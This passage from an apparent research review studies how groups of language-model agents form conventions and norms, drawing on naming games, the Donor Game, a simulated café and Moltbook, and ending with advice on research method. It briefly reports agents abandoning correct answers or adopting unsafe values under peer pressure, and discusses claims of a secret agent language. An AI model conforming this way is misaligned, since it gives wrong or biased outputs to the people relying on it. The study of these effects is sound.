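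Flint and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their groups of GPT-4o agents agreed at every size tested, although De Marzo and colleagues estimated a limit of about 80 agents for the same model. An agent's prompt in the naming game contains at most five interactions, whatever the group's size, while the prompt in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment gains a line for each extra agent. But the naming game also rewards agreement, so prompt length may not be the only reason for the difference.

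In one of Itkin's checks, GPT-4o was asked only which opinion was more common, and it did equally well with short and long lists. Itkin treats this as support, because it shows that a longer prompt doesn't always reduce performance. But if GPT-4o can find the majority in a long list when asked to, its perception can't be the whole problem. More likely, it can count the opinions but often doesn't when asked which one to support. Researchers could test this by telling the model to count first without giving it the totals.

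Itkin found no group size limit for three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek chat model. The DeepSeek result depends on Itkin's threshold for agreement, β = 1, which is looser than De Marzo and colleagues'. DeepSeek's β stayed at about 1.9, at which about 97% of the agents in a large group would end up on one side. Under the stricter threshold, DeepSeek groups would stop reaching unanimity at about 45 agents. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even slight majorities almost perfectly, so the limits measured on models from 2023 and 2024 probably don't apply to them.

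For the older models, Itkin estimates limits of about 900 agents for GPT-4o and 1,600 for Llama 3.3, a later version of the Llama model that De Marzo and colleagues used. These estimates also differ greatly from the original ones. The looser threshold explains some of the gap, and Itkin says the test probably overestimates β in small groups. It is therefore fairly well established that some older models have a limit, but the size of that limit is still uncertain.

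### When preference and conformity combine

De Marzo and colleagues tried to remove the models' preferences so they could study conformity alone. Most real groups would have both. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, combines them in one equation. In a debate of this kind, several agents answer a question independently, see one another's answers and then revise their own over several rounds. For two options, the equation is approximately

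*m*(next round) = tanh[(*Km* + *h*)/*T*],

where *K* is the pull of the other agents, *h* is the agents' own leaning and *T* is the temperature. If *h* is zero, this is De Marzo and colleagues' equation with β = *K*/*T*. Lowering the temperature strengthens both the leaning and the pull of the others.

For example, take *h* = 0.1 and *K* = 0.5. If the agents start from their own leanings, the equation gives these shares for the favoured option:

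| Temperature | Agents deciding alone | Agents after debating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 87% |
| 0.25 | 69% | 99% |

Okawa found this pattern in realistic tasks. Groups of ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents recommended investments, and groups of six GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 agents judged which of two chatbot answers was better. At temperatures below 0.5, the investors soon agreed on portfolios concentrated in American stocks, and the GPT-3.5 judges agreed on favouring answers that GPT-3.5 had written. The investors' returns also fell, and the judges' decisions matched human ratings less closely.

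Some of that uniformity would appear without any debate, because copies of a model at a low temperature tend to give the same answer. But the bias grew after the first round, when agents had seen each other's answers, so interaction contributed too. Conformity may not always have been the cause. When Okawa estimated how strongly each model followed the others, DeepSeek V3 had the highest value, but the GPT-4.1 models had negative values, meaning that they tended to move away from the others' choices. This makes GPT-4.1 Nano's rapid agreement on investments hard to explain by conformity.

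The equation may also be misleading for large groups. Okawa's *K* grows with the number of agents whose answers each agent sees, so larger groups should conform more strongly. But De Marzo and colleagues found that β usually falls as groups grow. Okawa's debates were small, so both results could be right for the group sizes tested.

### Conforming to a wrong answer

Agents lose nothing by following the majority when any choice would do, as in the driving game, but doing so when one answer is correct can discard what individual agents know. Suppose 11 agents each have a 60% chance of being right and make mistakes independently. If they vote without consulting each other, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If ten of them copy the first, the group will be unanimous but right only 60% of the time. Copies of one model often make the same mistakes, so voting separately would help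 them less than this.

Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that models that did very well on a simple visual test when tested alone began to give wrong answers under peer pressure. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch similarly found that many people misjudged the length of a line after hearing others do so. Dolan adds that peer pressure can lead models to adopt unsafe values. In ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, De Marzo warns that conformity alone can leave a population misaligned even if each agent is aligned by itself. Testing one agent at a time would miss this kind of misalignment.

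Mixing different agents seems to reduce a group's bias. Okawa found weaker biased agreement in groups containing one agent each from GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3 than in groups of three copies of one model. Combining agents that ran at different temperatures also reduced bias and improved performance in the investment and judging tasks. Letting each agent see fewer of the others' answers also weakened agreement. These measures would be counterproductive in a group that needs an arbitrary convention, because they work by making agreement harder.

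Which agents meet also matters. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had agents debate whether a ship remains the same ship after every part has been replaced. Each agent held an opinion on a seven-point scale and debated only with its neighbours in a network. An agent moved one point towards a neighbour's opinion if it accepted the neighbour's argument, and one point away if it rejected it. Opinions converged more easily when agents often had neighbours who disagreed with them, while separate camps could survive when most neighbours already shared an agent's opinion. Agents' opinions also changed differently depending on which of two models was used, even in similar networks, so the network alone didn't determine whether a group agreed.

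## What happens to human norms when agents interact for days or weeks?

Researchers have studied what happens to norms about smoking, tipping and sharing in a simulated café, in a game played over ten generations of agents, and on a social network that thousands of agents joined. The naming game cannot show this because its agents can only pick a word. The agents in these studies started with human norms from their training text and could keep, change or replace them. To judge whether a group made a norm of its own, it helps to ask whether the rule was missing from both the prompt and human practice, whether agents responded when somebody broke it, and whether newcomers adopted it.

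### A smoking ban in a simulated café

Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, put ten agents in Smallville, a simulated town that other researchers had built, and followed them for two simulated days in its café. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three of them were "norm entrepreneurs", who try to persuade others to adopt their standards. The architecture has four parts:

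1. **Creation.** A language model reads each entrepreneur's description and writes five norms to match, with a score from 1 to 100 for how important each one is.
2. **Spreading.** An agent that sees behaviour in conflict with its norms may speak to the offender. Agents also search their conversations and their thoughts about what they have seen for possible norms.
3. **Evaluation.** An agent accepts a possible norm if it matches the conversation or thought it came from, has the right label, and neither repeats nor contradicts a norm the agent already holds. When the importance scores add up to more than 350, the agent merges related norms into broader ones.
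4. **Compliance.** The agent's norms appear in its prompt when it plans its day, and again when it turns the plan into actions.

The researchers measured how many agents had stored each norm, how many followed it in their plans and actions, and how often agents came into conflict. They ran the simulation five times, and the same three norms spread every time:

| Norm | Agents in favour at the start | Entrepreneurs in favour | Result |
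|---|---|---|---|
| No smoking indoors | 7 of 10 | 3 of 3 | All agents adopted and followed it |
| Be quiet in public | 5 of 10 | 3 of 3 | All agents adopted and followed it |
| Tip after meals | 5 of 10 | 2 of 3 | Spread in every run, but only by the end of day 2 |

Much of this came from the design. The agents' descriptions already contained opinions on all three subjects, and the prompts told entrepreneurs to start a conversation whenever they saw a conflict. The prompt for writing norms used a ban on indoor smoking, with an importance of 100, as its example, and the prompt for planning the day gave the example of having lunch and tipping afterwards.

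The evaluation step also favoured the entrepreneurs, because only they started with norms that a new norm could contradict. Carlos, one of the other agents, is a poet whose description says he likes to smoke while he talks to people, but he had no stored norm that conflicted with the smoking ban when he heard about it. If he had started with the norm that people may smoke where they like, the same check should have rejected the ban.

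Ren and colleagues take the tipping result as a sign of the entrepreneurs' influence, because opinion was evenly split and the side with two entrepreneurs always won. The example in the planning prompt could also explain the result. Rerunning the simulation with two entrepreneurs against tipping and a different example in the prompt would help separate the two explanations.

One norm, "maintain a healthy environment", spread in all five runs although it was not in any agent's description or among the entrepreneurs' original norms. It is the best candidate for a norm the agents came up with themselves, but it is also the kind of general statement that the merging step is meant to produce, and the idea is already familiar to people.

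The experiment does show that agents can talk one another into a norm that goes against their described tastes. When Carlos lit a cigarette, a pregnant customer explained the harm to him, and he apologised and put it out. Twelve minutes later he was smoking again, and an entrepreneur told him that it was forbidden. He then stored the ban as one of his own norms, and on the second day he reminded another smoker of it. The architecture did not require the customer to object, because she was not an entrepreneur, but she was described as disliking smoke.

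Agents also accepted norms sooner than they followed them. More than 70% had stored each of the three norms within a quarter of a day, but it took nearly three quarters of a day for that many to comply, and much longer for tipping. No newcomers arrived during the two days. The researchers also did not run the same agents without the architecture, so we don't know how many would have stopped smoking indoors anyway.

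### Passing cooperation on to newcomers

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) included newcomers. Its agents play the Donor Game, in which 12 agents start with 10 units each and meet in pairs for 12 rounds. One agent in each pair decides how much to give up, the other receives twice that amount, and the roles alternate. No two agents meet twice, so the recipient can never repay the donor, and giving makes sense only if other agents reward it.

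The agents can gain a lot by cooperating. If nobody gives anything, each finishes with 10 units. If everyone always gives everything, the first round raises a pair's total from 20 units to 30. In each of the other 11 rounds, the agents whose turn it is to give hold all the units, so the total doubles. Each pair finishes with 30 × 2¹¹ = 61,440 units, or 30,720 per agent.

At the start, each agent writes itself a one-sentence strategy. After the last round, the richer half of the group survives, and six new agents replace the rest. The newcomers read the survivors' strategies and scores and are prompted to modify this advice into their own. The researchers did five runs per model, each lasting ten generations, with every agent in a run using the same model.

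| Model | Opening donation of a sample agent, generations 1 and 10 | Change in average donation per generation, best run | Encounters with punishment, when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40%, then 62% | +4.35% | 0.06% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no figure stated | +1.23% | 14.29% |
| GPT-4o | 20%, then 6% | −1.65% | 1.65% |

Only the Claude groups became reliably richer on average over the generations, but two of their five runs failed. In the failed runs, the first generation gave away 44% and 47% of its units on average, and in the successful ones 50%, 53% and 54%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation cannot develop if early generosity is below some threshold. Five runs are weak evidence for this, because even if early generosity made no difference, the two failures would be the two least generous runs one time in ten.

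The agents' prompt contained an explanation of the game and an instruction to maximise their own units, but nothing about rewarding generosity. By the tenth generation, the sample Claude strategy gave more to generous partners and cut its donation to anyone who had recently given less than 24%. So the agents responded to violations of a rule that was not in the prompt. But such rules are common among humans, and the models may also have read about this game.

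Donors saw what their partner had last given and to whom, and could follow that chain back for up to three rounds. When the researchers cut the chain to a single link, cooperation grew less among Claude agents, possibly because donors could no longer tell selfishness from punishment. If A gave B nothing, A looks selfish to a donor who sees only that link. A second link may show that B had given nothing either, so A was withholding help from someone who had refused to help others. If the group punishes A for this, it will discourage its members from enforcing the norm.

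In another version, donors could also spend units to destroy twice as many of their partner's. Gemini agents did this so often that their groups became poorer. Claude groups became richer, but punishment itself is very unlikely to have been the cause, because Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters. The five runs had 3,600 encounters (six pairs, 12 rounds, ten generations), or 7,200 counting both games each generation played, so that rate amounts to between two and four punishments. Either the threat of punishment was enough, or these five runs went better by chance.

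New agents adopted the survivors' strategies, which the prompt told them to start from. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and new GPT-4o agents less so. Cooperation may therefore have grown among Claude agents partly because Claude tends to make a strategy more generous when it rewrites one, whether or not generous agents do better.

There does not seem to be a direct replication, but *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment that includes the missing control. Twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, and the model wrote each new agent's instructions by varying those of a successful agent. In one market, which fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the control condition,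 a program chose at random which agents to remove and which to copy, and accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. The rise in the control condition could be due to chance (p = 0.117), but if it is real, rewriting alone produced about half of the improvement. Choosing survivors at random in the Donor Game would show how much of Claude's growing generosity also comes from rewriting alone.

Pilgrim and colleagues' agents never met or learned how the market paid them, so they had no norms in the sense used here. But the study's second market shows how a norm could disappear without anybody rejecting it. That market charged agents for every token (a word or piece of a word) they produced and did not penalize mistakes. Accuracy fell to 10% because agents whose instructions led them to write out their working went bankrupt. Norms of explaining one's reasons or checking before acting also require extra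 words, so they might disappear the same way.

### Moltbook

The largest body of observations from 2026 comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents that opened in late January, where people were supposed only to watch. Owners configured their own agents, and researchers studied records of the accounts' posts rather than running an experiment. The studies therefore cover a great many accounts, but the researchers could not control what the agents had been told or even who was writing.

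In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to estimate how much of the activity on Moltbook came from agents acting on their own. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, so human intervention should make an account's posting times irregular. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. For example, gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours have an average of 4 hours and a standard deviation of about 4.2, so the ratio is 1.06. Li treated a ratio above 1 as a sign of human influence and one below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced.

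Li then traced six themes that had made headlines. None began with an account that looked clearly autonomous. Crustafarianism, a mock religion about crustaceans, started with an account that posted irregularly. The phrase "my human" was in the platform's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with that day, so the agents' habit of writing about "my human" may not have been a custom of their own.

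The timing method is less reliable than these results suggest. Li found no association between an account's timing and either its content or its owner's profile, so the main check on the method is a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. The paper reports in one place that human-influenced accounts came back first, and in another that autonomous ones did. The finding about "my human" doesn't depend on timing, since anyone can compare the posts with the instructions.

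In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked directly for norms in a month of records from about 148,000 accounts. They took the 189 communities with at least 100 posts, grouped similar posts, and had a language model judge whether each group followed a clear pattern. In 130 of these communities, at least one group did. But repeated patterns are weak evidence of a norm, because agents with similar instructions may post alike without influencing each other. In addition, 57% of all posts were standardised entries for trading a digital token, which a script could produce.

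These token posts did let the researchers study violations. They appeared in 47 of 160 communities that had nothing to do with trading. Agents wrote 886 posts discussing them, and 305 of those were complaints, for example that spam had driven out real conversation. Some complaints came from communities the spam had never reached. This is fairly good evidence that accounts object to violations without a researcher prompting them, but people established the norm against spamming forums long ago. Feng and colleagues also treat every account as an autonomous agent, so some of the complaints may have been a person's idea.

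Manik and Wang's *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) covers 39,026 posts, according to *Form Without Function* (2026), and about 18% of them contained language urging others to do something. Risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies that upheld a norm, such as warnings against unsafe behaviour. Manik and Wang see this as a sign of social regulation emerging without central moderators. But developers train models to warn about unsafe instructions, so an agent might give the same warning on its first day, or outside Moltbook. Researchers could measure the community's effect by showing the same posts to the same models in an ordinary chat.

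### Did the agents change one another?

A community can pass on a norm only if its members respond to what others do, and two studies of Moltbook disagree on whether agents there did. Feng and colleagues compared what accounts wrote before and after their most popular post. Of 9,214 accounts, 71% wrote things further from their own descriptions afterwards, which the researchers attribute to the reward of upvotes. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found instead that agents ignored feedback and hardly reacted to the accounts they dealt with. Li, Li and Zhou conclude that how an agent develops depends mainly on its model or initial prompt.

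The evidence for an effect of upvotes is weak. Feng and colleagues also found that accounts generally drifted away from their descriptions over their first seven days, so later posts would probably match the descriptions less well than earlier ones even without a popular post in between. A fair test would compare accounts of the same age with and without a recent popular post. Assigning upvotes at random would be better still.

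The agents also had few chances to correct one another. About two thirds of posts received no comments, and only 0.5% of conversations went as far as a reply to a reply. An agent that breaks a rule learns nothing about it if nobody replies. Newcomers might also fit in from the start without learning anything, because 86% of accounts took part in only one community, and their owners or instructions may have steered them to one that suited them. Neither study distinguishes newcomers who adapted from those who already fit in.

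Li and colleagues tracked the words and short phrases that Moltbook's agents used. New ones appeared quickly at first and then at a lower, steady rate, while old ones kept dropping out. The average subject matter soon settled down, but individual posts remained very different from one another. The constant turnover looks more like ordinary changes of topic than a private language, which would need many agents to keep using the same unfamiliar expressions. Reports that the agents were inventing a secret language drew a lot of attention. Li could not settle where the idea came from, but posts claiming that such a language exists are not evidence that anyone used one.

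### Notes that outlive their authors

The evidence from TerraLingua is weaker still, although it comes from a simulation that its makers controlled. *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026), from Cognizant's own AI laboratory, describes agents that move around a grid, gather energy to survive, talk only to those nearby, and eventually die. They can leave written notes, called artifacts, that remain after they die. The simulation is therefore well suited to studying newcomers, who can read what earlier generations left and add to it.

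In one run, an agent left an artifact called Command Beacon, which ordered everyone to report to a particular square and threatened those who refused. Other agents responded with their own artifacts, including a manifesto for free collaboration. The order to gather at that square can't have come from human practice, whereas anti-authoritarian manifestos are very common in human writing. But a single agent's command is not a norm, and the other agents were contesting a rule, not punishing someone for breaking it.

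Some agents also left farewell messages or gave their remaining energy to others before they died. Cognizant points out that the system did not require the messages and that they brought no direct advantage. But the agents knew they were mortal, and language models are trained on many examples of people's last words, so the agents may have written farewells without learning the custom from each other. It would be much better evidence of a custom passing between generations if later agents had copied a detail of an early farewell that had no precedent in human writing. Striking examples cannot show how often newcomers left farewells, or whether they would have written the same ones without reading any.

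*The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) reports, from published investigations, that groups of OpenAI's agents in 2026 chose names for themselves and came to share conventions. Some of these conventions arose several times in parallel, which raises a similar doubt because shared training might also explain it.

### People among the agents

If people were behind many of its accounts, Moltbook was an unplanned mix of humans and agents. Li studied how far human influence carried there. Threads started by human-influenced accounts drew more comments, about 24 on average compared with 15 for threads started by autonomous ones. But the character of the opening post faded faster in the human-influenced threads as agents replied to it and to each other, with a half-life of 0.58 steps down the chain of replies, compared with 0.72 in autonomous threads. At those rates, about 30% of the original character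 is left after one step in a human-influenced thread, and about 38% in an autonomous one.

So people may have been good at starting conversations on Moltbook but not at setting their tone for long. This result comes from only 267 threads and depends on the doubtful timing method. The records also don't show whether the owners came to write more like their agents.

Researchers could test whether people adopt agents' conventions or agents adopt people's by letting a group of each settle on a different name in the naming game, then mixing the groups. In experiments on committed minorities, a single committed agent could turn Ashery and colleagues' Llama 3 groups away from the letter Q, while Centola and colleagues' human groups held out against much larger minorities. If these differences carried over to mixed groups, Llama 3 agents would adopt the people's name far more readily than people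 would adopt theirs. Llama 2 groups were harder to convert than the human groups, so people mixed with Llama 2 agents might adopt the agents' name instead.

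## Which research methods suit each question?

A dozen agents that all end up driving on the right may have learned a rule or made one. To find out whether they learned it, researchers have to compare them with the community they joined. To find out whether they made it, researchers have to ask whether another dozen, starting the same way, might have ended up on the left. The two questions need different experiments:

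| | Acquisition | Emergence |
|---|---|---|
| **What the agents start with** | Skill at the task, but no knowledge of the local rule | No shared rule, and ideally no preference among the options |
| **Who fixes the target** | The community | Nobody |
| **What researchers vary** | The community's rule and the newcomer's evidence about it | Group size, memory, network and the names of the options |
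| **What they measure** | The newcomer's success with members of the community | Whether each group agrees, how fast and on what |
| **Right baseline** | An agent with the same training but no evidence about the community | Chance if the agents are neutral, otherwise a simple model with the same biases |
| **Usual error** | Testing the agent with its training partners | Counting agents in one group as independent evidence |

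### Starting points and targets

A newcomer should already be able to do the task, since otherwise its failures may have nothing to do with the rule. Researchers can check this by telling a second copy of the agent the rule and seeing whether it succeeds. They also need to know that the agent hadn't learned the rule before it arrived, which is why Wynn and colleagues invented their own rule.

In emergence studies, researchers should measure individual bias before the agents interact. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran a naming game with ten letters on Gemini 2.0 Flash. They prompted the model for a letter 2,000 times with no history and got each letter about equally often.

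Even a check of this size can miss a small preference. If a letter's true share is 10%, the measured share has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a letter with a true share of 11% could easily be mistaken for neutral. For their two-letter games, Ashery and colleagues collected 5,000 to 10,000 first choices from each model. This precision matters because, in the simple naming game they used for comparison, agents biased towards one of two names soon all adopt that name.

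Both teams also shuffled the list of letters, but that doesn't remove a preference for a particular letter. Researchers can cancel that preference by repeatedly swapping which letter stands for which option, as De Marzo and colleagues did.

Studies of how conventions emerge should not set the outcome in advance, including in the prompt. *The PIMMUR Principles* describes a fake-news simulation in which the prompt instructed agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe whatever fits one's existing views. When the paper's researchers deleted that instruction, the share of agents who believed the fake news fell from 56% to 33%.

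### What to vary

An acquisition study should include communities with different rules, so that no fixed habit succeeds everywhere. Researchers should also hold out some situations and communities for the final test. Held-out situations, such as junctions missing from the recordings, show whether an agent learned a rule or memorised examples. Held-out communities show whether the learning method works in general or only in the communities its designers had in mind.

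Researchers can also vary the source of an agent's evidence about a norm. In *NormGym* (2026), a testbed built around unfamiliar community norms, language-model agents learned from their own violations but not from seeing others break or obey a norm. Training hardly improved their ability to learn from others. A final score could hide this weakness, because an agent that has broken every rule once may still score well by the end.

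Studies of how conventions emerge need to change one feature of a group while keeping the rest the same. In Shymanski and colleagues' model, for example, committed agents move by swapping places with a neighbour. This leaves the network unchanged, so only movement can explain any difference in the results.

Varying two features in combination also helps. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert placed 16 agents on each of eight networks and gave them memories of two, five or ten interactions. Longer memories made groups settle more slowly in decentralised networks but faster in centralised ones, so a study of only one kind of network would have given a misleading answer about memory. The centralised groups also tended to stay split between several letters instead of agreeing on one. Measuring only speed could have led the researchers to mistake this for quick agreement.

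Runs that stop before the group agrees cause a similar problem. Suppose five groups agree after 20 rounds and another five still disagree when the simulation stops at round 100. Averaging only the groups that agreed gives 20 rounds, which is too low because it leaves out the slower half.

### Counting runs instead of agents

One run of a naming game shows that a group can agree, but not whether it could have agreed on something else. To find that out, researchers need many independent runs, each starting with new agents and empty memories.

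Suppose that individual agents are neutral between options A and B, and that 70 of 100 groups settle on A. If interaction favoured neither option, the expected share would be 0.5, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05.

The observed share of 0.7 is four standard errors from chance. A split at least this uneven would occur by luck only about once in 13,000 such experiments, so this is strong evidence of a collective bias.

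The calculation uses the number of runs because agents in the same run influence each other. In a smaller experiment with 20 groups of 24 agents, suppose 14 groups settle on A. If we counted all 480 agents as independent, the standard error would be about 0.023, and the result would appear to be almost nine standard errors from an even split. But only the 20 group outcomes are independent, so the correct standard error is about 0.11, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time.

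Longer runs don't solve this problem. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert recorded 691,200 interactions but had only 18 runs for each combination of network and memory, so the standard error of a success rate could be as high as about 0.12.

An even split is the right baseline only when the agents are neutral. For biased agents, Flint and colleagues compared the results with a simple naming game in which agents have the same initial bias and never change it. Any difference then comes from how the language models respond to their histories. Phi-4 groups came closest to this baseline but still differed strongly from it on five of the 11 word pairs.

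As a further check, Itkin suggests discarding any group-level result that appears even when agents follow a policy with no behavioural content. EconAgent, a simulated economy with language-model households, drew attention for reproducing Okun's law, a relationship between unemployment and output. Itkin found that this relationship followed from the simulation's accounting, so it would have appeared whatever the households did. EconAgent also produced a link between unemployment and inflation, which did depend on the households' behaviour.

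### Testing a newcomer among strangers

Acquisition studies need repeated training runs too. Suppose that researchers train 20 agents separately by self-play, and that 11 learn to drive on the right and nine on the left. Each agent completes 95% of its trips in a community that uses its side of the road and 10% in one that uses the other. A randomly chosen agent placed among right-drivers has an expected success rate of

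(11/20 × 0.95) + (9/20 × 0.10) = 0.5675,

or about 57%. No agent actually succeeds 57% of the time. If the researchers tested a single agent on 1,000 trips, they would get a precise figure close to 95% or 10%, and either would misrepresent the training method. The 57% is uncertain as well, with a standard error of about nine percentage points, because another 20 training runs might divide differently.

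A method for learning the community's rule therefore has to beat 57% among right-drivers. It also needs a test among left-drivers, where the agents trained by self-play would average about 48%. Without that second test, an agent that always keeps right could pass for a good learner, because it scores 95% among right-drivers without learning anything from them. A good learner should score about 95% in both communities.

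If the researchers tested each agent only with its training partners, all 20 would score 95%. Cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, would expose the problem, but agents trained by the same program may still share habits that outsiders lack. The most convincing test pairs the agent with members of the target community it hasn't met, and these should be people if the community is human.

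### What each tool is good for

Evolutionary and statistical-physics models are best for studying how conventions emerge in large groups. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) says the physics approach aims to trace regularities in a whole society back to interactions among many fairly simple individuals. Such models can prove that a mechanism is enough to produce agreement and show how the time needed to reach it changes with group size. Evolutionary models like Young's can also show which convention lasts when agents sometimes make mistakes. But the modeller chooses the rule that agents follow, so a model cannot show that real people or programs follow it.

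Itkin tested when a simple rule, fitted to a language model's choices, can replace the model in a simulation. The rule works best when every agent responds to the same population-wide figure, such as the inflation rate, because random differences between agents average out as the group grows. When agents respond only to their neighbours, the error may not shrink, however large the group.

Reinforcement learning from scratch can show what rewards and interaction produce without human knowledge. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) argues that if agents start with no human language, researchers can attribute self-referring signals to the task, whereas a language model may have inherited them from its training text. Researchers can also block or corrupt the channel between agents to test whether the signals matter. For studies of how agents learn existing norms, reinforcement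 learning can supply reference communities with known conventions, as in Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game. However, designers still choose the rewards, and a norm of punishing may exist only because they reward agents for punishing.

Bayesian inference is most useful for studying how agents learn existing norms, because it shows what a newcomer could reasonably conclude from the evidence. An agent that has seen three people walk round a lawn shouldn't be faulted for being unsure about the rule if an ideal reasoner would be unsure on the same evidence. What the reasoner concludes depends on which rules it considers and how it expects people to behave without them, and it can't learn a rule it never considers, however long it watches.

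Simulations with language models are the obvious way to study groups of language models, and they can handle norms that people express in words. They are less reliable as substitutes for human groups. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) points out that the agents tend to behave like one average person, which makes them a poor guide to societies whose members differ. It recommends using these simulations to find social patterns and suggest hypotheses, rather than to reproduce a real society exactly.

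To learn how people acquire or form conventions, we eventually need experiments with people. Researchers can assign participants to groups at random, control who meets whom and add confederates, as Centola and colleagues did. But human groups are expensive, so experiments tend to be small and short, with low stakes. Participants may also recognise a game, which Barrie and Törnberg compare to data contamination in language models. They cite a finding that economics students are more likely than others to reach an equilibrium in coordination games.

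Field observation covers norms that matter to people over years, but the researcher usually can't control who promotes a new norm or how others react. This may partly explain why estimates of tipping points vary so much more outside the laboratory. Ashery and colleagues contrast the 25% threshold from Centola and colleagues' experiment with field estimates of 30–40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership, and with cases in which 0.3% of a population set off a linguistic or social change. Field studies may also count different people as committed, so these figures don't necessarily contradict one another.

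### How far to trust a simulation

More runs reduce the effect of chance, but they don't show whether a result depends on an arbitrary detail of the prompt. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player who wants a high payoff, but the researchers formatted it as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. They ran each version 30 times and treated each run as one observation.

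GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when their persona was written as a bulleted list instead of prose. The largest effect of layout was about as big in Claude Haiku 4.5, roughly half as big in Gemini 2.5 Flash and only about one point in DeepSeek V3.2. Running a single layout three hundred times wouldn't have revealed this effect, nor would comparing layouts only in DeepSeek. Changing how the prompt presented past rounds had little effect, so researchers can't easily guess which prompt details matter.

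Ye and colleagues distinguish changes to the simulated situation from changes to its description. If a convention forms on one network but not on another, we learn where the finding applies. If it forms when the rules are in a paragraph but not when they are in a list, the finding is probably about the prompt. They also think the amount of checking should depend on the claim. Simulations used only to suggest a hypothesis need the fewest checks, those used to explain a social process need more, and those used to advise on policy need the most.

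*The PIMMUR Principles* applies six criteria to 576 simulation studies. The agents must have varied profiles, actually interact and keep a memory. The prompt must not steer them or reveal the purpose of the experiment, and the researchers must compare the results with data about real people. Only 14 studies met all six criteria, and 91.1% clearly failed at least one. About a quarter of the studies on how norms, institutions and culture emerge included a comparison with real data.

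Its researchers also reproduced five published results under stricter conditions. Four weakened or changed, while the fifth, on how social networks grow, held up. The researchers had picked studies that steered the agents or revealed the study's purpose, so this isn't a failure rate for the whole field. Their estimate that 50.6% of prompts steered the agents too much is rough, because the language models that judged the prompts often disagreed. GPT-5.6 Terra passed 28% of the prompts and Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 73%.

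Some of the six criteria apply only to claims about people. Ashery and colleagues state that their agents do not stand in for human participants. A group of identical agents suits their study because it isolates how one model behaves, and the results don't need to match human data. Steering is a problem whether a study makes claims about people or about models, because a convention that the prompt asks for hasn't emerged in any useful sense.

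Studies that make claims about people need evidence about whole groups as well as individuals. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists ways researchers have checked simulations against people, such as comparing a model's ratings with average human ratings or asking people to guess whether a person or a machine wrote a text. A model could pass both tests and still produce groups that behave unlike human groups. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) therefore calls for evidence that the agents, the mechanisms and the group's overall behaviour each match what the simulation is supposed to represent.

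### Separating recall, learning and agreement

Language-model agents may follow a rule because they learned it in training, because they are copying an established community, or because they have adjusted to one another. An experiment could separate these explanations by varying whether the model's prior preference matches the rule and whether a community already follows it.

Suppose researchers choose several pairs of words for a naming game in which matching on either word earns the same reward. They designate one word in each pair as the local rule. New agents choose the designated word 60% of the time in some pairs and only 40% of the time in the others.

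In the condition with an existing community, one newcomer joins 23 residents programmed to always use the designated word. Language-model residents would be less suitable because they might abandon the word on their own, as Ashery and colleagues' Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q. In the condition without a community, 24 new agents start with empty memories. They are not told which word is designated, so the designation is used only to score the results.

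There are three hypotheses. Agents that only recall will keep choosing according to their prior preference, whatever their partners do. Agents that only learn from a settled community will copy a word if nearly everyone uses it, but otherwise fall back on their own preference. Agents that adjust to one another will respond even when their partners disagree among themselves. The table gives the expected use of the designated word:

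| Situation | Only recall | Only learn from a settled community | Adjust to one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Community, prior agrees** | Newcomer stays at 60% | Newcomer rises from 60% to nearly 100% | Newcomer rises from 60% to nearly 100% |
| **Community, prior conflicts** | Newcomer stays at 40% | Newcomer rises from 40% to nearly 100% | Newcomer rises from 40% to nearly 100% |
| **No community, prior agrees** | Group stays mixed, at about 60% | Group stays mixed, at about 60% | Each group agrees, probably on the designated word more often than not |
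| **No community, prior conflicts** | Group stays mixed, at about 40% | Group stays mixed, at about 40% | Each group agrees, probably on the other word more often than not |

The clearest way to test whether an agent is only recalling its model's preference is to place it in a community whose rule conflicts with that preference. If the newcomer adopts the rule, it must have responded to the residents. This test can't show whether the agent would help form a convention in a group that had none, because the other two hypotheses both predict the same rise in adoption. Testing agents in groups with no established residents distinguishes those two hypotheses.

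Agreement within each run is better evidence than the winning word that agents in these groups adjust to one another. Flint and colleagues found that interaction can reverse a model's initial preference, so agents that adjust might settle on the word they initially chose less often.

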